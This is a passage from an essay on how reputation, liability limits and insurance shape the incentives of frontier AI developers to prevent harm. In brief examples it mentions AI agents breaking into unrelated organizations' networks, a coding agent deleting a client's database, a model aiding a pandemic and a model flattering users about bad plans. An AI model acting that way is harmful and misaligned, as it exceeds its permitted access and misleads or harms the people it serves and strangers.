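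In 26 of these cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products or telling the market important news too late. Share prices in this group fell by an average of 2.62 percent over the three days around the announcement and did not recover over the next ten days. In the other 14 cases, the company had wronged people it had no dealings with, for example by failing to check for money laundering or trading to manipulate another company's share price. Share prices in this group rose by an average of 0.24 percent, which was not statistically different from zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

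Across the whole sample, Armour and colleagues estimate that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, and they find that it was unrelated to the fine's size. In the pollution data, however, larger fines went with larger losses. One would expect this difference if investors worry mainly about the fine when a firm pollutes, but mainly about the customers when a bank has misled them.

With only 14 cases, the true average loss could be about 2 percent, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The average did stay close to zero when the researchers added back some of the cases they had dropped, which brought the group to 23. The harms were also rather abstract. Half of the original 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly, which seem unlikely to make anyone boycott a bank.

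Earlier research supports the same conclusion, however. Karpoff surveyed it in 2012, and Armour and colleagues report that it found large reputational losses when a firm wrongs its customers, suppliers or investors, and small, insignificant ones when it wrongs the public. In a column for VoxEU, they argue that regulators should therefore impose much heavier penalties for wrongs to third parties.

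Firms also seem to know whose opinion matters to their profits. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, studied how companies responded when serious environmental or social misconduct came to light, as with an oil spill or a major labor verdict. The companies did more to improve their reputations, but these efforts typically didn't benefit the people they had hurt and appeared to be aimed at consumers, whoever the victims were.

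### How far these results can be stretched

Most of the violations in these studies were small. The median fine or damage award in the 1999 paper was $600,000, and Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that reputational losses may be negligible because the typical violation does little harm. They leave the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, out of their second comparison because it was so unlike the rest. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of ordinary pollution, but it means the results are of little use for understanding disasters.

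The only evidence on harm to strangers comes from single cases, and they don't agree. Flammer (2013) reports that Exxon's shares fell about 6 percent after its tanker spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, from $44.50 on the day of the spill to $41.75 in April, and recovered by June, even though people considered the spill one of the most damaging environmental incidents ever. BP's shares fell much more after its 2010 spill. Flammer suggests that shareholders may have come to care more about how companies treat the environment, but notes that the two companies differed and that BP's spill was worse.

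I don't think the comparison shows that reputation has become a strong restraint. BP faced tens of billions of dollars in cleanup costs, fines and damages, so its shares would have fallen a long way even if no customer had cared. The replication also found that the average share-price reaction to environmental violations had become smaller, whereas we would expect it to have grown if Flammer's explanation were right. More generally, a study that finds a fall in share prices after a penalty doesn't show that the company lost any reputation unless the researchers subtract what the company will have to pay.

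Brady (2017), in an undergraduate thesis on the same question, suggests that the losses might simply take longer to appear. A share price can reflect losses many years away, but only if investors expect them. In the 1999 data, investors don't seem to have missed much. Karpoff and colleagues found later news reports about 64 of the cases, and share prices barely moved when those came out. But investors had seen plenty of pollution cases before. They would have much less to go on after the first accident of its kind, and their first estimate of its cost could be much too high or much too low.

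Subtracting legal penalties from the total loss also assumes that legal and reputational losses are separate. *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) argues that they aren't, because people judge a wrongdoer partly by the penalty it was risking. For example, a company that breaks a rule despite a very heavy fine may look more reckless than one that breaks a rule nobody enforces. A higher fine could then also damage the company's reputation, and the subtraction would not show what would happen if the law changed.

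### How strangers can still reach the firm's profits

Strangers can hurt a firm's profits if they persuade someone else to act, and regulators are the most powerful example. In August 1985, Louisiana officials announced that they would close a waste facility run by Rollins Environmental Services because of problems including air emissions and possible groundwater contamination. The company's shares had an abnormal return of −31 percent over two days. Harm to people who weren't customers could still reduce the company's profits, because the state could close the facility.

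This case was extreme, but Karpoff and colleagues also found that share values fell more when a state or local agency brought the action than when the federal government did. One explanation they offer is that local governments can impose significant costs on the companies they pursue. A waste company with a bad record may also struggle to get permission for its next incinerator, especially if people living near the site vote.

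Customers sometimes punish a firm for harming strangers. Some will boycott a polluter because they care about the river. Others may suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records also falsifies its quality tests. The second reaction is probably more reliable because these customers are protecting themselves, but it depends on how closely the misconduct resembles something that could happen to them.

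An engineer who is ashamed of an accident can quit, and the firm then loses a supplier of labor just as it might lose a supplier of steel. A frontier AI developer could be unusually exposed, since its future profits depend on a fairly small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. But if those researchers also own a lot of its shares, they have a financial reason to defend the company instead.

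All of these routes work only if people can see the harm and know which firm caused it, and if someone with power over the firm cares enough to use that power. A customer with a ruined order can respond without any of these conditions.

### Who gets hurt when an AI system goes wrong

A useful way to sort the harms an AI developer might cause is by whether the people who are hurt, or who fear they will be next, could protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere. If they could, the developer's profits are at risk even if nobody sues. Their ability to do so differs greatly depending on whether the harm is a wrong answer, a damaged database, a break-in or a pandemic.

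A paying user who gets a wrong answer can cancel or switch to a competitor's model. A developer whose models are often wrong will lose revenue this way, so its franchise gives it a good reason to improve them. But users have to notice the errors, and someone who uses a chatbot to fill in a tax return may find out about a mistake two years later, or never. Developers therefore have more reason to fix errors that users spot immediately than ones that come to light slowly. If users enjoy an answer that is bad for them, such as praise for a foolish business plan, the developer may even profit from it.

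Business clients are better placed to punish a fault. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, deletes a client's customer database. The client will probably find out within hours, and it will know whose agent did it. It may be spending millions of dollars a year with the developer, which gives it some bargaining power. It can also claim compensation if its contract allows, though such contracts often cap the amount. Franchise value probably does more to prevent this kind of harm than any other. The main weakness is that a client may find it too expensive to leave if it has built its own products around one model.

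The client's own customers are in a weaker position. A hospital might use a model to decide which patients to see first, and the model might put a dangerously ill patient at the bottom of the list. That patient has no dealings with the developer, so the harm reduces the developer's profits only if the hospital suffers for it and blames the model. A hospital that patients can sue has a reason to blame the model, but a welfare office that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits may suffer so little that it renews its contract with the developer.

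The victim of a break-in may have no connection to the developer. More than once in 2026, an AI agent got into the computers of an unrelated organization. Such a victim can sue, call the police or complain publicly, but it has no subscription to cancel. The developer loses business only if its clients see the break-in as a sign that they are at risk too. A bank that runs the same agent on its internal network has good reason to ask whether the agent would stay within its limits there. But the bank may well keep paying if the developer convinces it that the break-in happened under conditions no client would face.

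A pandemic started with a model's help would hurt the developer's customers along with everyone else. But the customers would count as strangers when judging the developer's incentives, because canceling a subscription would not make anyone less likely to catch the disease, and the model would still write code as well as before. Courts might not do much to restrain the developer either. Victims would have to show which model the attacker used and that its help made a difference, and investigators might never find out.

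The developer would lose some sales because a pandemic damages the whole economy. This gives it a reason to be careful, but the lost sales are only a small part of the total harm. Its owners would lose much more if a government closed the company, or if the public became so angry that no client dared to use its models. Either seems quite likely if investigators traced the attack to one developer, and much less likely if they couldn't. The developer's incentive to be careful therefore depends a lot on whether anyone keeps the records needed to trace an attack, and a developer worried only about its franchise might prefer that no one keep them.

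Some of the work developers do for their customers also protects strangers. An agent that reliably stays out of folders its client has put off limits is probably less likely to enter someone else's network without permission. But a filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen does nothing for an ordinary customer, and it will sometimes block a biologist who has a good reason to ask. The developer pays for the filter and may lose the biologist's subscription, while nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it.

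## Compare the harm with everything the owners can lose

Even when an accident would drive away a firm's customers or bring in a regulator, the owners can't lose more than A + V, where V is the firm's franchise value and A is its other assets. How much this limit matters depends on how large the harm is compared with it.

For a company with traded shares, the market value is roughly A + V. A is the company's cash plus the quick-sale value of any property somebody else would buy, minus its debts. The rest of the market value is V.

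Under the worked example's assumption about how well care works, owners whose possible loss (S) is smaller than the harm (H) leave a risk about H/S times the efficient one. Dividing the harm by the firm's market value gives a quick estimate of this ratio. If the harm is $5,000 billion, a $500 billion firm would leave about ten times the efficient risk, which matches the gap in the earlier table, and a $2,500 billion firm would leave about twice the efficient risk. These are best cases, because most accidents would not take everything the owners have. The rule does not hold when the owners' stake is so small that they spend nothing on care.

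If the harm is less than everything the owners can lose, the firm can bear the whole loss. Any lack of care must then have another cause, such as courts that rarely find out who did the damage.

### Owners can lose everything while victims get little

Suppose the same firm, with $100 billion of other assets and $400 billion of franchise value, owes $300 billion for an accident that its customers don't much mind. Investors lend it the missing $200 billion against its future profits, so the victims get all their money and the owners lose $300 billion.

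Now suppose the accident causes such a scandal that the customers leave for good, so the firm has no future profits to borrow against. The owners lose $500 billion, and the victims share the $100 billion of other assets. The owners had more to fear from this accident than from the other one, but the victims get a third as much.

The right measure for judging whether owners will try to prevent an accident is everything they would lose, including the franchise. Whether victims will be paid depends instead on what would be left afterwards for a court to seize.

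Hou (2023) recounts in *Limited Liability* that the asbestos maker Johns-Manville concealed the health effects of its products for decades and filed for bankruptcy in 1982, when it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits. It set up a fund of over $2 billion for the victims, but claims kept arriving, and by 2019 successful claimants were receiving 5.1 percent of what they were owed. Because of limited liability, the shareholders did not have to pay the rest.

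Asbestos diseases take many years to appear, which further weakened the owners' incentives. A shareholder who sold before the lawsuits began collected years of dividends and lost nothing. His sale price would have reflected the coming claims only if the buyer had known about them, and the company was hiding the evidence.

### What firms did when the law changed how much they could lose

If limits on liability make firms careless, conduct should change when the limits do. American industry offers several tests.

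Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards like asbestos, which cause very large damages long after exposure. They argued that a large company can avoid these damages by giving up its most dangerous work and buying the product from a small firm, which will have little money to pay workers who fall ill. They tested this with regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when, they say, changes in liability rules made outsourcing hazardous work more attractive. According to a later summary by Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Ringleb and Wiggins found a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations and attributed it to large companies outsourcing risky operations.

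This is suggestive, but small firms start up for many reasons, and other evidence is mixed. Che and Spier also cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who argued that oil companies facing higher liability for spills brought more of the work in-house, perhaps to control more closely how carefully it was done. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares US states whose hazardous-waste laws changed at different times, found that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

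A Supreme Court case provides a cleaner test. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that have closed. If a subsidiary caused the pollution and can't pay, the agency may try to charge the parent company. Some federal appeals courts used to allow this whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or was able to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that standard and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

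The ruling gave parents more protection in the regions with the broad test and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants then rose by 5 to 9 percent in the regions where parents had gained protection, relative to the other regions.

In their working paper, Akey and Appel used EPA records on 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They looked at ground pollution over the five years after the ruling, since that is what Superfund mainly deals with. They compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. The same-parent comparison matters for the franchise-value argument because those plants had the same franchise behind them but differed in how much of their cleanup bill could reach the parent.

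The extra pollution came from plants taking less care. They made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes, while Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less solvent, which makes sense because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors also seem to have understood that this protection was valuable, since shares of the most exposed parents rose about 1 percent more than expected around the oral arguments.

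A rise of 5 to 9 percent is modest, and the plants still had to obey other environmental rules. But the ruling only partly changed one way in which a parent company could have to bear one kind of cost.

Texas moved the limit in the other direction with a law passed in 2001, which required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or buy similar cover so that money would be available even if the firm failed. Before that, drillers could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with it. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects.

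The new rule took effect in March 2002, but it applied to each driller only from its next annual license renewal, which falls in a month that the state regulator assigns. This helped him because, for a year, some drillers were covered by bonds while similar drillers were not yet.

Boomhower's online appendix shows how small most of these businesses were. Sixty percent of the producers had annual revenue below about $251,000, in 2010 dollars. In an ordinary year about a tenth of all firms left the industry, and the bond requirement added another 5 or 6 percentage points. Nearly all of this came from the bottom:

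| Producers by size | Left the industry, year before the rule | Left the industry, first year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The smallest 80 percent of producers also cut their output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Boomhower found no measurable effect at their license renewals in other years.

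After the requirement took effect, the number of wells that departing firms orphaned, or left for someone else to plug, fell from about 16 a month to about 3. The rate at which drillers broke the state's rules fell by about 23 percent. These are before-and-after comparisons, so tougher enforcement or a change in oil prices could explain part of the improvement. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and did not change meaningfully among large ones, which a general trend would not easily explain.

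Much of the gain in Texas came from small firms with the worst environmental records leaving and most of their production moving to larger firms with better records. Akey and Appel, by contrast, found less care and no clear change in production. One reason for the difference may be that a bond costs money every year, so it affects whether a marginal well is worth running, while a parent's protection from future cleanup bills mostly affects whether new equipment is worth buying.

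None of these studies covers a firm worth a trillion dollars or an accident that has never happened. They are relevant to such a case because the same ratio matters, between what a firm can lose and the harm it can do to others. A trillion-dollar company is large relative to the damage if it might cause $20 billion of it, but small if it might cause $10 trillion. The Texas results give some reason to think that bankruptcy protection would affect the company's conduct only in the second case.

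### How owners put assets out of reach

A firm's owners also have some control over how much they can lose. Taxi accidents in New York City rose by 41 percent in the 1990s, and Che and Spier describe what happened to many of the victims. A jury awarded $3.2 million to a man permanently disabled in one accident, but he couldn't collect it and settled for $132,000.

The taxi companies' medallions, which allow cabs to operate, were worth about $275,000 each. But owners often borrowed against them, so if a company failed, the lender had first claim and little was left for anyone else. Owners of large fleets also split them into many companies with two or three medallions each, so that an accident involving one cab didn't endanger the rest of the fleet.

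Che and Spier use a small example to show how borrowing affects care. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from driving. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 20 percent if he is careless and 10 percent if he takes care, which costs him effort equivalent to $18.

If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. The entrepreneur has $200 to lose in an accident. Being careful reduces his expected loss by $20, so it is worth the $18.

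If the victims have first claim instead, the lender gets nothing after an accident and charges about 11 percent interest to make up for it. That leaves the entrepreneur only $167 after repaying the loan. Being careful saves him $16.70, so he doesn't take care. For a loan of a given size, then, putting the lender ahead of the victims makes the borrower more careful, which is the opposite of what most people would guess.

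But the owner can choose the size of the loan. If the lender is paid before the victims, the owner can borrow $500 instead of $300, pledge the medallion and the $200 of earnings, and spend the extra money or put it out of the victims' reach. He then has nothing left to lose, so he takes no care. The best rule in Che and Spier's model pays the lender first, up to the amount the business needs, then pays the victims, and only then repays any lending beyond that amount.

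This applies to franchise value too, because firms can borrow against future profits. Che and Spier mention the bonds that David Bowie issued in the 1990s, backed by future revenue from albums he had already released. If a company did the same with its expected profits and paid the proceeds to its shareholders, the franchise would still be valuable, but the shareholders would have much less to lose from an accident.

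This trick works less well when an accident would destroy the profits that back the loan, because the lenders would lose too, and they would charge more or insist on precautions. Lenders don't mind who is driving a taxi as long as the medallion would survive a crash. So owners can most easily protect the assets that would survive an accident, which are also the ones victims could otherwise have collected.

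For an AI developer, the nearest thing to a medallion is its computer chips. Trout notes that it was unclear in 2025 whether Elon Musk's xAI owned or rented the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer, which would have been worth about $4 billion. Victims could try to collect the value of chips that xAI owned outright, but they would get little or nothing from chips it had rented or borrowed against for their full value.

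### Making shareholders pay the rest

The most direct solution would be to abolish limited liability for harm to strangers. In the early 1990s, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should be liable for such harm in proportion to their shareholdings. Hou quotes their conclusion that there "may be no persuasive reasons" to prefer limited liability over this rule for corporate torts, the legal term for such wrongs.

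In the earlier example, the company has $300 million of assets and owes $1 billion, and the pension fund has $2 million of its shares. The fund owns one 150th of the company, so under this rule it would owe one 150th of the missing $700 million, or about $4.7 million, on top of the $2 million it had already lost. It would not have to cover other shareholders who couldn't pay. A fund that expected such bills would want to know the company's safety record before buying shares, and would pay less for shares in a dangerous company.

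The argument is strong in principle. Lenders can charge a risky company more, and customers can go elsewhere, but the people downstream of a factory never agreed to extend credit to its shareholders.

The main reply is practical. Victims of a company with a million shareholders would have to bring a million small claims, many of them in other countries. Wealthy investors could hide their assets or hold the shares through a company with no other property, which would again limit what victims could recover. Hou also reports a worry that investors would refuse to finance risky but useful ventures.

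Hou's own model supports a version of this worry. A firm that must pay for all the harm it does takes more care, but its costs rise and it produces less. If customers and workers gain a lot from the firm's output, limited liability can be the better rule. Competition weakens this case for limited liability, because when one of many rivals cuts back, the industry's output hardly falls. Hou therefore favors protecting natural monopolies from liability and making firms in competitive industries bear more of it.

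That creates an awkward choice for anyone who wants monopoly profits to make AI developers careful. In this model, the output lost because of full liability hurts the public most under a monopoly. But that output would have to be extremely valuable to outweigh even a small chance of trillions of dollars in damage.

### How large the AI developers are next to the harm

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked in 2025 whether frontier AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of the worst harm a model could cause.

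The owners of the largest technology companies clearly had a lot to lose. Alphabet and Meta each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and market values in the low trillions.

The start-ups varied more. Mistral was worth about $6 billion and Scale AI about $13 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have exceeded the owners' entire stake in either company. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and OpenAI $300 billion, but both were losing money. Most of the start-ups' value also lay in assets that were hard to sell, such as algorithms and a brand, or in employees, who could leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid it. Trout thought OpenAI might raise the money from its investors, or go bankrupt if they panicked.

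He expected xAI to cope better, partly because Musk, the world's richest man, was behind it. This seems too generous. Limited liability protects Musk's other property just as it protects a pension fund's, so any payment from him would have been voluntary. He would have had a financial reason to pay only if the rescued company was worth more than the bill.

Trout puts more weight on the race for market share than on an inability to pay. In that race, a start-up's owners worry more about falling behind this year than about a rare disaster. He admits he was surprised to conclude that an inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, since he had earlier argued that it was.

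His company figures are now badly out of date. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for OpenAI's annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one source for a run rate above $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July.

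None of these figures is audited. A revenue run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it doesn't measure profit. A valuation from a funding round is based on the price some investors will pay for a small part of the company, and the whole company would sell for much less the day after a disaster. Even so, $20 billion is now less than four months of revenue for either company at the reported rates, and less than OpenAI was hoping to raise in a single round. For these two companies, Trout's conclusion about a $20 billion liability looks better supported today than when he reached it.

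The answer is different for larger harms. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests two for comparison: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The table uses Trout's 2025 figures for Alphabet and Meta and the $1.4 trillion price for OpenAI. Its entries are rough judgments and assume that a court holds the company liable for all of the harm.

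| Damages | Alphabet or Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Pays in full | Probably pays, if need be with new money from investors |
| $125 billion | Probably pays, by borrowing or selling assets | Pays only if investors still believe in its future profits |
| $1 trillion | More than its net assets, so it pays only by raising money against future profits | Owners lose most or all of their money, and victims probably get a small part of theirs |
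| $10 trillion | Owners lose everything, and victims get a fraction | Owners lose everything, and victims get very little |

Anthropic is probably in much the same position as OpenAI. If investors valued its revenue at the same multiple, it would be worth about $1.3 trillion, but that is a guess based on two uncertain numbers.

Trout's conclusion stops holding at a lower level of harm for compensating victims than for deterring owners. For compensation, it fails first at the start-ups, perhaps at around $100 billion, because they would have to raise the money when investors trusted them least. Alphabet could pay several times as much. OpenAI's shareholders could lose up to $1.4 trillion whether or not any of it reached the victims, so for harm up to that amount, the company's size need not weaken their incentive to prevent an accident.

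If the harm is $10 trillion, every developer's size affects how much risk it leaves. By the rule of thumb from the worked example, a company worth $1.4 trillion would leave at least seven times the efficient risk, and one worth $3 trillion would leave more than three times. Their owners would also gain nothing from a plan that limited an outbreak's damage to $5 trillion instead of $16 trillion, because they would lose the whole company either way.

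Friedman starts from harms of this size and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that no single AI firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and lists this first among the reasons developers spend too little on safety. He proposes making the rest of the industry pay what the responsible firm can't. He and Trout disagree less than it appears, because a $16 trillion pandemic is 800 times as large as the liability Trout considered. Trout's argument is stronger than Friedman's for large developers facing a $20 billion accident, but not for a pandemic.

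Trout also asks whether Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks they wouldn't, and that the usual model leaves out too much because it includes only the money a firm has today. But $80 billion is less than 1 percent of a $10 trillion harm, so the thought experiment can't show that an inability to pay is unimportant for harms that large. It may show that the people who run these companies have motives that no amount of money at stake would change.

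Friedman acknowledges a weak point in his own case. If courts rarely hold a developer liable, as may happen with a pandemic that nobody can trace, it makes little difference how much the developer could pay.

The comparison also has to be repeated as valuations change. With OpenAI valued at $1.4 trillion, its owners have more to lose than a $1 trillion accident would cost everyone else. If the company were worth $300 billion again, as it was in March 2025, the same accident would cost everyone else more than three times what the owners could lose.

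## Check whether insurers or governments would carry the loss

The owners of a $1.4 trillion company have less to lose from an accident if an insurer would pay the damages or a government would keep the company from failing.

Insurance can remove a firm's incentive to prevent accidents or preserve it, depending on whether the premium reflects the firm's precautions. Suppose a chemical company has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $2 billion in damages. New valves would cost $3 million a year and lower the chance to 0.8 percent. Without insurance, the valves save the company $4 million a year on average, so it buys them. Now suppose it has a policy that pays all the damages for a premium of $20 million a year. If the premium is the same whatever the company does, the valves save it nothing, so it doesn't buy them. This is the same moral hazard that made the insured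 bank gamble. But if the insurer inspects the plant and cuts the premium to $16 million once the valves are installed, the company buys them.

A premium of this kind also makes a company pay for carelessness sooner. The accident may not happen for decades, and a manager who skips the valves will probably have left by then. Trout points out that managers hold their positions for only a few years, and that a higher premium makes them feel some of the danger now. Insurance priced this way can make a company more careful than it would be uninsured.

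However, liability insurance covers damages but not the profits a firm loses when its customers leave. In the formula for the owners' stake, it reduces aH, the firm's share of the harm, but not bV, the lost franchise value. A food company with full liability cover still has good reason to keep its food safe. A polluter with the same cover, whose customers don't care about the river, may have no reason to protect it unless the premium depends on how carefully the firm operates.

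### Which firms would choose to buy cover

A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might do has little reason to buy liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proves this for anyone who is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. In his example, someone with $10,000 has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. A policy that pays out $1,000 would cost him $100 and leave him with $9,900, which he would still lose in an accident. His expected cost would rise to $1,090. The extra $90 would pay for compensation the victim would not otherwise receive, so he has no reason to buy the policy.

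If someone who could cause more harm than they can pay for is required to buy liability insurance, the effect on their care depends on whether the insurer can observe it. Shavell considers someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to her if she is uninsured. If she has $500,000 of cover and the insurer can observe her care, the same reduction lowers her premium by $500. If the insurer can't observe her care, paying the premium makes her less careful because it leaves her with less to lose.

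Firms do buy liability insurance. Trout notes that insurers are often better than their clients at handling claims and preventing losses, and that large business customers will rarely deal with an AI developer that lacks the usual policies.

Franchise value gives firms another reason to buy insurance, which Shavell's model leaves out. Suppose the firm with $100 billion of other assets and $400 billion of franchise value has an accident that costs it $120 billion in damages but doesn't drive away its customers. If nobody will lend it the missing $20 billion, it fails and its owners lose all $500 billion. With a $20 billion insurance policy, it could pay the victims and stay in business, and its owners would lose only $100 billion.

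If the premium tracked the risk, those owners would act as though they had $120 billion at stake, which equals the harm the accident would do. Under the worked example's assumptions, they would accept an accident risk of about 1.7 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Economists would call this an improvement, because fear of losing the franchise had made the firm more careful than the harm justified. The people at risk might disagree, since their chance of an accident would be about four times as high.

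If the accident would do $5,000 billion of harm, the $20 billion policy can't save the firm. The owners lose everything with or without it, so the premium benefits only the victims, as in Shavell's example. We should therefore expect firms to insure against accidents they could survive, but not against ones that would ruin them even with insurance. If a law made the owners buy the policy and the insurer priced it perfectly, the remaining risk would fall from 0.4 percent to about 0.385 percent.

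### What makes a loss uninsurable

Some losses are too large for insurers to carry. Trout treats $20 billion as the limit of cover for one company, and a company would have to combine several of the biggest policies, which run to a few billion dollars each, to get that much. All American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out. That surplus has to cover unexpected losses on every house, car and factory they insure. The coronavirus pandemic may have cost the United States $16 trillion, more than fourteen times the insurers' surplus.

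Insurers also need some estimate of how likely a loss is. They can charge extra if the estimate is rough, but they do badly when they haven't considered the danger at all. Before September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers came through the coronavirus pandemic fairly well because they had long included epidemics in their models. But business-interruption insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

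Even a modest loss is hard to insure if it hits many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the clients' accidents are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $200 million. If a single fault would hit all 1,000 clients together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. It needs to keep $10 billion available, and its clients have to pay for that.

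AI could easily produce losses of this kind because thousands of companies build their products on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier developers sell access to. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) treats this dependence as the main obstacle to insuring AI, since one developer's failure could lead clients of many insurers to file claims at once.

Finally, an insurer can't pay claims if the disaster bankrupts it too, and no policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout has suggested that a government could still charge developers premiums for such a risk. The premiums would then work as a tax on the risk, and no one would expect to make a claim.

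Owners bear an uninsurable loss themselves until they run out of money, so insurance doesn't weaken their reasons to be careful. But they also have no insurer to inspect their work or charge them more for cutting corners.

### What insurers covered in 2026

AI developers mostly rely on insurance policies written with other risks in mind. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a developer's product gives a client wrong information or puts a bug in the client's software. Commercial general liability insurance may pay if an AI system in a physical product injures someone, and some cyber policies may pay for a security hole that an AI agent created. According to Trout, very few of these policies mentioned AI at the end of 2025, so insurers could argue that they had never agreed to cover it. But courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous, and insurance brokers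 expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen up to then.

Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI from their policies. Trout cites a trade report from November 2025 that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to introduce general liability exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). In April 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

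Other insurers see an opportunity in covering AI. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout lists start-ups that offer this cover or help insurers price it, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

Neither trend makes much difference to the largest harms, because ordinary policies would not cover them anyway. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company has a $5 million limit per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total for a data breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits. Large companies stack many policies to get more cover, but each typically adds only $5 million to $15 million.

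If a coding agent deletes a client's database, an insurer may well pay, unless the policy has one of the new exclusions. That insurance somewhat weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the loss, but the developer can still lose the client. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, insurers would cover only a tiny fraction of the harm, so any moral hazard in AI catastrophes is more likely to come from governments.

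### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and similar attacks, is the closest precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The department hoped insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, then charge less to companies that used them.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why this mostly didn't happen. Checking a large company's computers takes time and expertise, so insurers send questionnaires instead. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to switch this on for some old accounts. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. And insurers may avoid keeping detailed records of what went wrong, because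 people suing their clients could obtain the records. Most insurers now set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, since there is even less data on AI accidents and even less agreement on how to prevent them. They would rather have regulators require audits, tests and incident reports from the start.

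Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard across industries. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that some insurers require it, but think these insurers have struggled to check that clients use it properly.

Trout notes that two worldwide cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in claims that year. They had priced the risk well enough overall. He adds that this is little evidence of whether they charged each client the right amount, which is what matters for safety. If a chemical insurer charged every plant the same $20 million, it could make a steady profit while giving no plant a reason to buy the valves.

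The disagreement is largely about whether frontier developers would be like cyber insurance clients. A cyber insurer has many clients, so it can survive their accidents and learn from them. Trout thinks an insurer with only a few very large AI developers as clients would have to study each one closely, because a single claim could ruin it. That seems right, but he also concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover against catastrophes. Without such a law, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction looks more likely.

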